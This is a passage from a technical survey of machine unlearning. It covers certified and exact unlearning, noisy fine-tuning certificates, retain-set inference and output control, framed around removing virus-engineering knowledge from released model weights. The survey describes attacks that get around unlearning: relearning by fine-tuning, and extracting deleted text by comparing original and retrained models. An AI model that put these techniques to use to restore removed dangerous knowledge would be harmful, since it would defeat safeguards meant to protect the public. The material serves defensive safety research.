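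Suppose an attacker now trains both models to output $y=1$ at $x=1$, using gradient descent on half the squared error, $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. The derivative of this loss is $-(1-ab)b$ with respect to $a$ and $-(1-ab)a$ with respect to $b$. Since $b=0$ in both models, these equal $0$ and $-a$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore leaves $a$ unchanged and sets $b$ to $\eta a$, so the output at $x=1$ rises from $0$ to $\eta a^2$. This is $\eta$ for the model with $a=1$ and $0.01\eta$ for the model with $a=0.1$, a hundredfold difference.

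The difference persists, though it becomes less extreme. With η = 0.1, the model starting at $(1,0)$ passes an output of 0.5 after 6 steps, while the one starting at $(0.1,0)$ takes 31. If $(0.1,0)$ were the retrained model and $(1,0)$ the unlearned one, the unlearned model would match the retrained model's outputs perfectly but fail badly on relative resistance. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found the same problem in language models trained to imitate the answers of a model that never saw the topic.

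Alkhatib and colleagues would drop the comparison with retraining and give statistical guarantees about the deployed model's outputs, such as a limit on how often it produces harmful content. This is sensible for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning. It doesn't help the official, because the guarantee applies to the model as published, which the attacker will change.

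Some popular unlearning methods can't reliably match a retrained model's outputs in the first place. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) count an unlearned model as matching a retrained one if the average squared difference between their predictions stays below a chosen tolerance. They study local methods, such as gradient ascent, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

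Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end with slightly different weights, and then both unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If the initial gap between them is $g_0$, the gap after $t$ steps is

$$g_t=(I+M)^t g_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $X$ contains the inputs of the $k$ forget examples. Squared error is a valley, and ascending a valley is the same as descending a hill, so here the gap really does grow exponentially in the directions that the forget examples span. In all other directions it stays constant. Yu and colleagues show that the squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data eventually exceeds a positive constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, for some positive ρ that depends on the data. After enough steps,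 at least one of the two models must be far from any single retrained model.

An attacker who relearns the forget set descends the same loss that the developer ascended. In this linear model, each small step of relearning multiplies the gap between the two models by $I-M$, which shrinks the gap in the directions where unlearning widened it. Two models can thus make very different predictions after unlearning but similar ones after the attack. Neither a large nor a small difference in outputs before an attack implies a difference of similar size afterward.

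Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets in sequence. They varied only the position of the dataset that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, then used gradient ascent or one of two related methods to make the models unlearn the refusals. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 5.3 to 7.9 if the refusal data had come first, second or third, but by only 0.18 if it had come last. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also varied by over 20% with the order.

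The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods. Retraining trivially meets their standard, and the theorem does not rule out certified methods that also meet it.

### Certificates for neural networks

A certificate for a neural network has to limit the growth of the gap without knowing $L$. Koloskova and colleagues do this by limiting the length of every update. The developer first scales the original weights down, if necessary, to a total length of at most $C_0$. The developer then fine-tunes on the retain set, capping each gradient's length at $C_1$ and adding Gaussian noise after each step.

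Any two starting models are then at most $2C_0$ apart. An ordinary step could multiply the gap by $1+\eta L$, but a clipped step adds at most $2\eta C_1$ to it, whatever the loss looks like. After $T$ steps, the noise has to mask a gap of at most $2(C_0+\eta C_1T)$. The noise from all $T$ steps contributes to masking it, so the variance needed per step is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+\eta C_1T)^2 .$$

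More steps spread the noise more thinly but also give the gap more time to grow. The best compromise is $T=C_0/(\eta C_1)$. Under these formulas, the total noise is greater than with a single injection, but each step adds less, and training on the retain set between steps can repair some of the damage.

The assumptions are weak in most respects. The original training can use any algorithm, and the loss need not be smooth or convex. The certified phase, however, must use plain stochastic gradient descent, without the running averages that most modern optimizers keep. The certificate also compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noise. Relative resistance therefore holds only in comparison with that noisy model, which could relearn faster or slower than an ordinary retrained one.

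Koloskova and colleagues rely on post-processing themselves when they fine-tune on the retain set, without clipping or noise, after the certified phase ends. The certificate still holds, and by the same rule it also holds after an attacker's fine-tuning. However, their experiments used ε = 1, which still allows a gap of up to 46 percentage points in accuracy after an attack.

The noise is large in absolute terms. With $C_0=20$, $C_1=10$, η = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a single injection needs a standard deviation of about 388 on every weight. Spreading the noise over 200 steps reduces this to about 58 per step, but the vector of all the original weights has a length of at most 20, so very little of the original model could survive.

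Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero at each step, lets the developer use less noise because it erases the starting point. Koloskova and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same clipping limits and a decay strength of 50, which at η = 0.01 halves the weights at every step. Accuracy fell almost to zero over 30 noisy steps, then recovered and overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass through the data. They infer that the procedure preserved useful information from the original model. But halving the weights 30 times shrinks them to about a billionth of their original size, so it is doubtful that the original model contributed much to the recovery.

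The savings over retraining were modest and shrank as the target accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, with a network of only 20,000 weights and a tenth of the images deleted, reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data instead of 18, and reaching 50% took 23 instead of 30. Another experiment used a larger network whose main layers came from public data, so only a small network on top needed unlearning. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, reaching 60% took 32 passes instead of 34. Training with differential privacy from the start did far worse, never exceeding 20% within 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

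Larger networks lose more accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* applied the same method to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. The paper proves that, within this style of analysis, the noise per step can't go below a certain minimum, however many steps the developer runs, though a different proof might allow less noise.

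In that paper's remedy, the developer divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each weight in the active block still gets noise with the full variance, but each step disturbs only a fraction of the model, so training has a better chance to compensate. The certificate sums the privacy loss across all the blocks, so the total guarantee is unchanged.

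The other part is to scale the noise to an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which is usually much smaller than $2C_0$. To estimate it, the researchers trained ten pairs of models, one on the original data and the other with some examples replaced. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and processed their batches in the same order. This pairing is valid because a certificate depends only on the two models' distributions, so a proof can pair their runs in whatever way makes the distances smallest. When one class of CIFAR-10 images was deleted, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

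The certificate holds only if the estimated distance is large enough. The paper treats the distance as a given and says that developers should measure it again if the kind of deletion changes. Ten pairs are enough to estimate a typical distance but too few to rule out rare, larger ones. Even if none of the ten exceeded the chosen limit, as many as a quarter of runs could still exceed it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Stewart's rule adds the probability of exceeding the limit to δ, so ten pairs could never support an overall δ of 0.00001. If later measurements show that the estimate was too small, the developer can recalculate ε for the same run without repeating the unlearning.

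All of these proofs also assume exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, therefore certify the finite-precision file that the developer will release. Over a long sequence of deletions, rounding errors build up in the stored totals that the developer uses to compute each new model. The parameters in the file may then perfectly solve the equations defined by those totals, even though the equations no longer match the remaining data.

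Their software either checks the method's certificate for the actual file, with a strict allowance for rounding, or computes an upper limit on the file's distance from the exact retrained solution. For a μ-strongly convex loss, this limit is the length of the gradient at the file's weights, divided by μ. If a file fails the check, the developer doesn't release it until it is repaired.

The check of distance from retraining works for linear regression and similar final layers on top of a frozen network, including a network with 3 billion weights. If an attacker fine-tunes only the final layer, with a convex loss and a small enough step, the certified distance won't grow. But an attacker who has the whole network can also fine-tune the frozen part, and then the certificate no longer guarantees that the distance won't grow.

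### When the attacker has more than the published weights

The post-processing proof doesn't cover an attacker with a saved copy of the original model, because the developer may have computed the unlearned weights from that model. For example, Guo and colleagues use a Newton step to remove an example from a linear model. Anyone who has the model from before and after the deletion can subtract one from the other to obtain that step, which the developer calculated from the deleted example. The certificate applies only to the later model, so it doesn't cover this difference.

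If the developer retrains from scratch with fresh random choices, the new weights don't depend on the old ones, and the proof still holds. But someone who also has the old model can learn a lot about the deleted data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (published at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), measured how much deleted text an attacker could extract with both models. They fine-tuned two public language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same public starting point, leaving out a tenth of the data. The simulated attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text, usually its first half, and tried to reproduce the rest by comparing the two models' predictions for each next word. The table gives the share of texts that the attacker completed in full.

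| Deleted data | Model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
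| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On synthetic patient records, extraction recovered none of the texts in full from the retrained model alone, 14% from the original model alone, and 21% from the two together. The size of the forget set made little difference. Having both models helped less when the original had trained for longer and memorized more, because most of the text could then be extracted from the original alone.

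Wu and colleagues tried two defenses. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as they had deleted reduced extraction only slightly. Adding enough noise to each training update removed most of the advantage of having both models, but left the model barely better on the retained data than before any fine-tuning.

These results don't contradict the definition of exact unlearning. The retrained model alone revealed almost nothing, and the rest of the information came from the original model, which the definition doesn't cover. The results matter most for privacy, because comparing the models helps to reconstruct particular texts that someone wanted removed. For the biosecurity official, the main problem would be an earlier release of the original weights, since anyone who downloaded them would have the virus knowledge and wouldn't need to relearn it.

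The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, is a less obvious source of information. Many optimizers store a summary of past gradients, and developers sometimes publish it with the weights so that others can resume training. Stewart studies the optimizer online L-BFGS, which stores its most recent changes in weights and gradients and uses them to estimate the curvature of the loss. In simulations with convex losses, he deleted recent examples and compared the rest of the run with one that had never included them.

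Correcting only the weights reduced the initial error by almost two thirds but left at least 88% of the error that accumulated over later training. Discarding the stored changes that came from deleted data, without correcting the weights, worked no better. Replaying the recent updates without the deleted examples removed the error completely. For older examples, the developer had to replay more of the training.

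A certificate on the weights therefore doesn't cover an attacker who also receives the optimizer's saved state. If the developer publishes only the weights, attackers have to start with a fresh optimizer, and the result of their fine-tuning again depends only on the weights and on data that the certificate allows for.

Stored information can also leak gradually if the developer publishes many models. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, consider algorithms that keep a hidden state and certify only what they publish. For every ε above zero, they construct an algorithm that satisfies its certificate at each release but eventually reveals a deleted record to anyone who sees enough later releases. Suppose each published model contains a digit, 0 or 1, that would be a fair coin toss after retraining, and the hidden state makes that digit match a deleted yes-or-no fact 52.5% of the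 time. A certificate with ε = 0.1 permits this at every release. After 1,000 releases, a majority vote recovers the fact about 94% of the time. Chourasia and Shah conclude that a deletion algorithm shouldn't keep any hidden state that depends on past data.

### Deletion requests that depend on earlier models

Most certificates also assume that nobody chose the forget set by looking at the trained model. But people may well ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such requests can break an otherwise exact guarantee. It examines the sharding scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues, which saves time by retraining only the shards that held a deleted example.

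Their example uses a dataset with exactly two copies of every item, divided at random into three shards. Each shard's model memorizes its items and gives no answer for anything else, and the three models vote. The majority is right only if the two copies of an item are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the items. If people then delete exactly the items that the system gets right, both copies of every remaining item are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the remaining data into new shards and restore accuracy to about two thirds. The unlearned and retrained systems differ so much that no finite ε would make the certificate true.

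The scheme fails because the deletions carry information about how the original run divided the data, and the developer keeps using that division. Gupta and colleagues detected the same effect in real image classifiers. They guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards. The models from those shards became less accurate than the others more often than exact unlearning allows. Adding modest noise during training made the effect undetectable but slightly reduced accuracy. Gupta and colleagues also prove that differential privacy can restore the guarantee if it hides the random choices made in training, but they say the constants in their theorem are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

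Methods that draw all their randomness after the request, such as full retraining with a new random seed, are already safe from this problem. The worst-case version of noisy fine-tuning should be safe too, since its noise is fresh and its proof holds for any starting weights, including those that prompted the request. The version that uses an estimated distance is more vulnerable. Someone who has studied the model could request the deletion of examples that shifted its weights unusually far, and the estimate might then be too small.

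Chourasia and Shah argue that even retraining from scratch can reveal a deleted record when deletion requests depend on earlier models. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database, which is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The published sum is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Suppose everyone with a negative number asks for deletion if the sum is negative, and everyone with a positive number does so otherwise. After exact retraining, the new sum is 2 if the database contained −1, and −2 if it contained 1. Someone who knows how people react can identify the deleted number from the new sum alone, although the developer computed that sum without it.

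The leak comes from the retain set, because the deleted record influenced which other records were deleted. Chourasia and Shah therefore require the unlearned model to be close to one that depends on neither the deleted record nor any requests it influenced. They prove that meeting this standard requires some privacy for the remaining records too. Their method uses noisy gradient descent, which protects the remaining records and erases the influence of deleted ones.

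Letting people base deletion requests on earlier models can also protect them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts two users. Bob's company collects all deletion requests, processes them together and publishes the final weights. The final model repeats his personal information, and he has no further chance to object. Alice can see how other people's deletions changed the model and respond with her own request. Barring such requests would make the proofs easier but leave people like Bob without a remedy.

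The leak that Chourasia and Shah describe probably matters little for relearning. Knowing why a developer chose certain documents may reveal something about those documents, but it wouldn't teach anyone to engineer a virus. The failure that Gupta and colleagues found is more relevant, since a developer might well probe a finished model for dangerous knowledge and then delete the documents that seem responsible. The proof of relative resistance still holds for that forget set if the developer retrains everything with a new random seed, but it may not hold if the developer reuses the old shards, even though the same scheme would have been exact for documents chosen before training.

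## What the retained data can still teach

A developer who has deleted a few thousand documents on engineering dangerous viruses still has the rest of the training data, called the retain set. It probably includes virology textbooks, protocols for growing cells, reports on past outbreaks, and other websites' copies of some of the deleted pages. Exact and certified unlearning leave the influence of this material in place, because the retrained model learns from it too. The retain set determines what the retrained model knows about the topic and how fast it could learn the rest, and ε and δ don't measure either.

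### Removing examples and removing what they represent

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two goals that need separate names. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing the concept or behavior that those examples represent. Let $F$ be the forget set and $F^{*}$ the complete set of training examples of the concept, so that $F$ is part or all of $F^{*}$. The two targets are then

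$$\text{untraining:}\quad U(A(D),F,D)\approx A(D\setminus F),\qquad\qquad \text{unlearning:}\quad U(A(D),F,D)\approx A(D\setminus F^{*}),$$

where ≈ means that the distributions of weights are indistinguishable. In both cases the algorithm is told only about $F$. To reach the second target, it has to generalize from the examples it receives to others that nobody has pointed out.

In this vocabulary, exact and certified unlearning are both untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and one star. The retain set has several more circles but few stars. A model retrained without the forget set still recognizes the two circles, because it learned what circles look like from the retain set, but it gets the star wrong. A model that had unlearned both concepts would fail on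 every circle and every star.

Methods built for untraining can do very badly when the forget set contains only some of the data whose influence should be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods that assume the forget set contains all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some of them. A developer who searches a web-scale dataset for documents about viruses will rarely find them all.

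Deleting an example sometimes changes almost nothing. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman defined a memorization score that measures this for a single training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-P_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the share of models trained on the full data that predict the example's label. The second is the same share when the example is left out of training. Suppose someone has labeled a photo of a cat "chair". If 95% of models trained with the photo answer "chair" and 1% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.94. For an ordinary, correctly labeled photo of a cat, the two shares might be 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01. Feldman's theory is that models need to memorize some examples because there is too little data on rare cases to predict them any other way. High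 scores therefore go mainly to unusual examples, and a document will usually score low if thousands of others explain the same thing.

Triantafillou and colleagues say that if every example in the forget set has a very low score, the right way to untrain is to leave the model as it is. But low individual scores don't imply a low score for the group. If the data contain two identical copies of a document, each may score close to zero because the other copy is enough to teach the model, yet deleting both could still remove the knowledge. To measure the group's effect, a developer would have to compare models trained with the whole forget set to models trained with none of it. Even that comparison covers only the models' answers, and models with identical answers can relearn at very different speeds.

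Triantafillou and colleagues use a differentially private model to show how much the two goals differ. A developer can leave such a model unchanged after deleting one record, though not after deleting thousands. With ε = 0.1 for each record and negligible δ, no record's memorization score can exceed 0.05. But the model may still have learned the concept thoroughly from many records without depending much on any one of them, so removing the concept would take a large change to the weights.

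### The deletion floor

Polat and colleagues call the retrained model's expected loss on a deleted record the "deletion floor". This is the $\Phi$ in their theorem on how far a certified unlearned model's loss can differ from a retrained model's. If the floor is low, the retrained model still predicts the deleted record accurately, and any unlearned model with a tight certificate must too.

They also show when a floor must be low. Take a deleted record with input $x_d$ and true value $y_d$, and a similar retained record with input $x_r$ and true value $y_r$. For a retrained model $f$, the triangle inequality gives

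$$|f(x_d)-y_d|\;\le\;|f(x_r)-y_r|+|f(x_d)-f(x_r)|+|y_r-y_d|.$$

The error on the deleted record is thus at most the model's error on the retained neighbor, plus the difference between its predictions for the two records, plus the difference between their true values. If the model's prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the second term is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. For example, if the error on the neighbor is 0.02, $L=2$, the inputs are 0.05 apart and the true values are 0.03 apart, the retrained model's error on the deleted record is at most 0.15. The floor can also be low without a close neighbor if the deleted record follows a general pattern that the model has learned.

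A single similar point left in the data can lower a retrained model's loss on a deleted point almost as much as many similar points do. Polat and colleagues generated datasets with 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated points, then deleted one family member and retrained. They divided the loss on the deleted point by the original model's error on test data and took the median over 300 datasets. This ratio was 0.326 when the deleted point had been the only member of its family, 0.041 when one other member remained, and 0.020 when 15 remained. Because every family grew at once, the datasets also grew from 250 to 1,600 points, and the extra data could have caused some of the improvement. But deleted isolated points kept a higher loss than deleted family members throughout, which suggests that the similar points themselves helped.

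Predicting the floor before retraining would be useful. Polat and colleagues tried this on 44,344 crystal structures, using the original model to estimate the three terms of the bound. In the larger of two models, the deleted records with high estimates had a median floor 4.9 times that of the records with low estimates. But the rank correlation between estimate and floor was only 0.26, and in the smaller model the low and middle groups had nearly the same floor. The developer would therefore have learned little about any particular record from these estimates.

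A low floor doesn't mean that the original model made little use of the deleted record. On 104 of 200 deletions, the larger model's prediction changed more than the smaller model's, yet ended up closer to the truth. All of these models used ridge regression, a linear method, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to language models. The floor is also only the starting point of the retrained model's relearning curve, before any attack. An attacker hardly needs to fine-tune if the floor on questions about viruses is low, but may still recover the knowledge quickly if it is high, depending on what else the model learned from the retain set.

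### Copies and near-copies

In the simplest case, the retain set still contains the deleted knowledge in another form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights could complete 151,598 such passages. The researchers then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

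The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Retraining without the passages is exact unlearning in the strictest sense, yet an attacker would not have needed to restore the ones the models could still complete. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for texts close to some of these surviving passages and found near-duplicates every time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the procedure with a newer open model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that many of the passages the model had memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate, which websites copy with small changes.

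When Liu and colleagues applied a stricter filter, deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages. Those it completed were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model reconstructing a passage by more creative means.

However, a model can learn a passage from text that shares no such run of tokens with it. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each and fine-tuned existing models on the copies. In one version they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, learned to complete the original text exactly. They built these copies to evade a filter, and ordinary web pages rarely evade one so well.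 But a developer who defines the forget set by matching strings can't be sure that the retain set lacks the content.

### Facts that imply the deleted fact

A retrained model may also infer a deleted fact from the facts that remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training documents. They gave well-known cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction to another city at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single statement identified a city. After fine-tuning, the model could often identify "City 50337" as Paris, place it in France and describe what people ate there, with none of the distances in its prompt and no written reasoning.

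In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from individual tosses, or the definition of a function from input-output pairs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but the ability was unreliable, especially for complicated structures. Both models are far out of date, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can't infer. But the training data was unusually favorable. It contained thousands of consistent clues to each answer, and the models already knew a great deal about Paris. A retain set with a laboratory method removed would probably contain fewer clues, many of them wrong or irrelevant.

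Related experiments suggest that models can combine information from different stages of training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen only these descriptions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. A model has likewise learned the retained facts before an attacker fine-tunes it, so it may learn more from the attacker's examples than they contain on their own.

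A user can sometimes infer removed information from what a model retains, without changing its weights. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that no longer has the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still has the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone can ask for those two facts and deduce the third. The user can also supply details the model lacks. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details may get an accurate guess about their health.

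### Skills that leave little to relearn

The deleted knowledge can also be completely absent from the retrained model and still be very quick to restore. A small example shows how. Let each input $x$ be a list of 1,000 numbers, and let the correct output for task $k$ be

$$y=c_k\,(u\cdot x),$$

where $u$ is a list of 1,000 numbers that all tasks share and $c_k$ is a single number for each task. The product $u\cdot x$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The model has the same structure: it computes $u\cdot x$ with weights that all tasks use, then multiplies by a coefficient for the task at hand.

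The developer has trained on 101 tasks and now deletes every example of task 101, for which $c_{101}=3$. Retraining on the other 100 tasks, with plenty of data, teaches the model $u$. The coefficient for task 101 stays at its starting value of zero. If $c_{101}$ is unrelated to the other coefficients, the weights contain no information about it, so the model meets Deeb and Roger's proposed condition for complete removal. The developer has also deleted the whole concept, because $F=F^{*}$.

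Now an attacker obtains one example of the deleted task, an input with $u\cdot x=2$ and the correct output 6. Only the coefficient $6/2=3$ fits this example, and it makes the model correct on every input. Ordinary fine-tuning finds this coefficient quickly. With $u$ held fixed, a step of gradient descent on half the squared error adds $\eta\cdot2\,(6-2c)$ to the coefficient $c$. At $\eta=0.1$, each step reduces the distance to 3 by 40%, so after 10 steps the coefficient is about 2.98.

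If the model had learned no other tasks, the attacker would need 1,000 examples to determine $c_{101}u$, because it has 1,000 entries and each example gives one equation. The retained tasks reduce that number to one, even though they contain no information about the deleted coefficient. A model that has exactly unlearned task 101 also needs just one example, so in this example the model has the strongest possible certificate but almost no absolute resistance to relearning.

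The result depends on the deleted task using the same $u$ as the others. If its correct output were $c\,(v\cdot x)$, for an unrelated list $v$ that no retained task uses, knowing $u$ wouldn't help and the attacker would again need 1,000 examples. How much of a real topic resembles each case is an empirical question. Isolated facts resemble the second case in that learning when one organization was founded reveals nothing about when another was. An attacker who fine-tunes a retrained model on some of Deeb and Roger's independent facts should therefore stay near chance on the rest. Skills are more likely to build on what the model has learned elsewhere. Someone who can already read technical protocols and plan experiments has less to learn about a new procedure, and the same may be true of a model.

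### Enlarging the forget set

If the forget set is too small, a developer could expand it to include every example of the concept. Untraining and unlearning would then be the same thing. Developers who filter a language model's data try to remove every such example before training begins. A larger forget set also means that the unlearned model has to match a retrained model that knows less, because the retrained model had less data to learn from.

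This works well against copies, as Liu and colleagues' stricter filter showed. Deciding where the concept ends is harder. Bogen and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image model to be unable to draw Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photos of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form would probably succeed but remove far more than anyone intended. Similarly, a few hundred papers about one virus could represent that virus, virology or laboratory technique, and the papers alone don't determine which.

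Choosing what to delete is harder when the developer also has to block inference. Wu, Yadav and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain, using a given set of logical rules. To protect the fact about Camila Flores's child, the developer can delete either her marriage or Xavier's fatherhood, and should also block every other route to the same conclusion. In their dataset of 100 fictional people, more than half of the family facts had at least 6 different minimal sets of deletions, and some had 17. They tested four unlearning methods on one target fact at a time, and the methods either left a way to deduce the fact or damaged more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

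Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to limit this damage in newer and larger models. They chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, searched each model for chains of facts that implied them, and compared three forget sets. The smallest contained only the target facts. The second added just enough supporting facts to break every chain, chosen to minimize the model's total confidence in the facts removed. The largest added all the supporting facts the search had found. The table gives results for gradient ascent. The forgetting score is 0 if the model's confidence in the chains is unchanged and 1 if every chain is broken.

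| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B: forgetting score | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen 3.5 27B: forgetting score | Qwen 3.5 27B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 0.80 | 89% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0.96 | 71% |
| Targets and enough facts to break each chain | 0.69 | 91% | 0.93 | 75% |

The Gemma model with the perfect score had collapsed, and it also scored zero on a test of general reasoning. Another method, given the same large forget set, kept 79% of the nearby answers and reached a forgetting score of 0.81, so gradient ascent caused at least part of the collapse. Retraining without the supporting facts might have done less harm, but Wang and colleagues did not retrain the models.

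Their search was also incomplete. It found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. With chain-breaking forget sets on Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think missed chains may partly explain the drop. Family relationships in a famous series of novels are also unusually easy to map, and nobody has a comparable graph of the facts from which a chemist or virologist might reconstruct a method.

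For some capabilities, there is no sensible way to identify all the data that would need to be deleted. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from many different kinds of pictures. They define unlearning only for concepts where removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful model for comparison. Much of what would help a model learn virus engineering, such as the ability to read scientific papers or plan a sequence of steps, looks more like edge detection than like a list of facts about one virus.

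Even when the forget set contains every example of a task, deleting it may not make relearning slow. The forget set for task 101 was complete in this sense. To make the attacker need 1,000 examples again, the developer would also have to delete the other 100 tasks, which would make the model useless.

### The dispute over the retrained model

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the retrained model is an unreliable standard. They prompted CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, and it produced recognizable images of SpongeBob, although they say he was absent from its training data. An openly licensed photo could still show a SpongeBob toy, so this may be a case of incomplete deletion. They also report that an image classifier's accuracy on some ImageNet photos fell from 84% to 33% when it was retrained without them. But when the retrained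 classifier gave a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one 95% of the time, the set included it almost as often as before.

They also object that outsiders can't verify retraining from a record of the training steps. Under certain mathematical conditions, a developer can produce a record that appears to show training without the deleted data but has the same updates as training with it. This weakens the developer's evidence that it retrained, but it doesn't change what a true certificate implies.

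In place of equivalence, Alkhatib and colleagues propose "output control". A rule $a$ decides whether each output is admissible (1) or not (0). For inputs $X$ with correct answers $Y$, the unlearned model $w$ has to satisfy

$$P_{\text{retain}}[a(w(X),Y)=1]\ge1-\alpha,\qquad P_{\text{forget}}[a(w(X),Y)=0]\ge\beta.$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, for example, the model must give admissible answers to at least 95% of questions from the retained distribution and fail to do so on at least 90% of questions from the forgotten one. A developer can check this by running statistical tests on sampled questions, without a retrained model. Unlike a certificate of equivalence, these tests would detect a model that had learned the topic from the retain set.

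The guarantee doesn't extend to fine-tuning, though. It covers only weights that satisfy the two inequalities, and an attacker's first few steps can produce weights that don't. A developer can also meet the definition by filtering the model's answers, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees can fail when users deliberately probe the forgotten material, and they leave protecting the weights to a separate line of research.

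A developer could apply the same tests after an attack. The fine-tuned model is also a fixed model, so its answers to fresh questions can establish that it still fails on at least 90% of the forgotten material. If the developer tries 50 attacks and allows each test a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a model, the chance of any wrong pass is at most 5%. This would be good evidence about those 50 attacks, but the tests would not cover any others. Requiring the inequality to hold after every attack within a budget would turn output control into a form of absolute resistance, which the statistical tests cannot prove.

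Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep defining "machine unlearning" by retraining and to use other names for other goals, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They accept that a retrained model may repeat deleted information that appears elsewhere in its data, and say that a correctly unlearned model should do the same. A company that doesn't want the model to answer even then is making a policy decision, which can't be settled by choosing a forget set. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction between removing data and suppressing outputs. A person who invokes a legal right to have their data deleted may not be asking for any particular change in the model's answers, and deleting the data wouldn't guarantee one.

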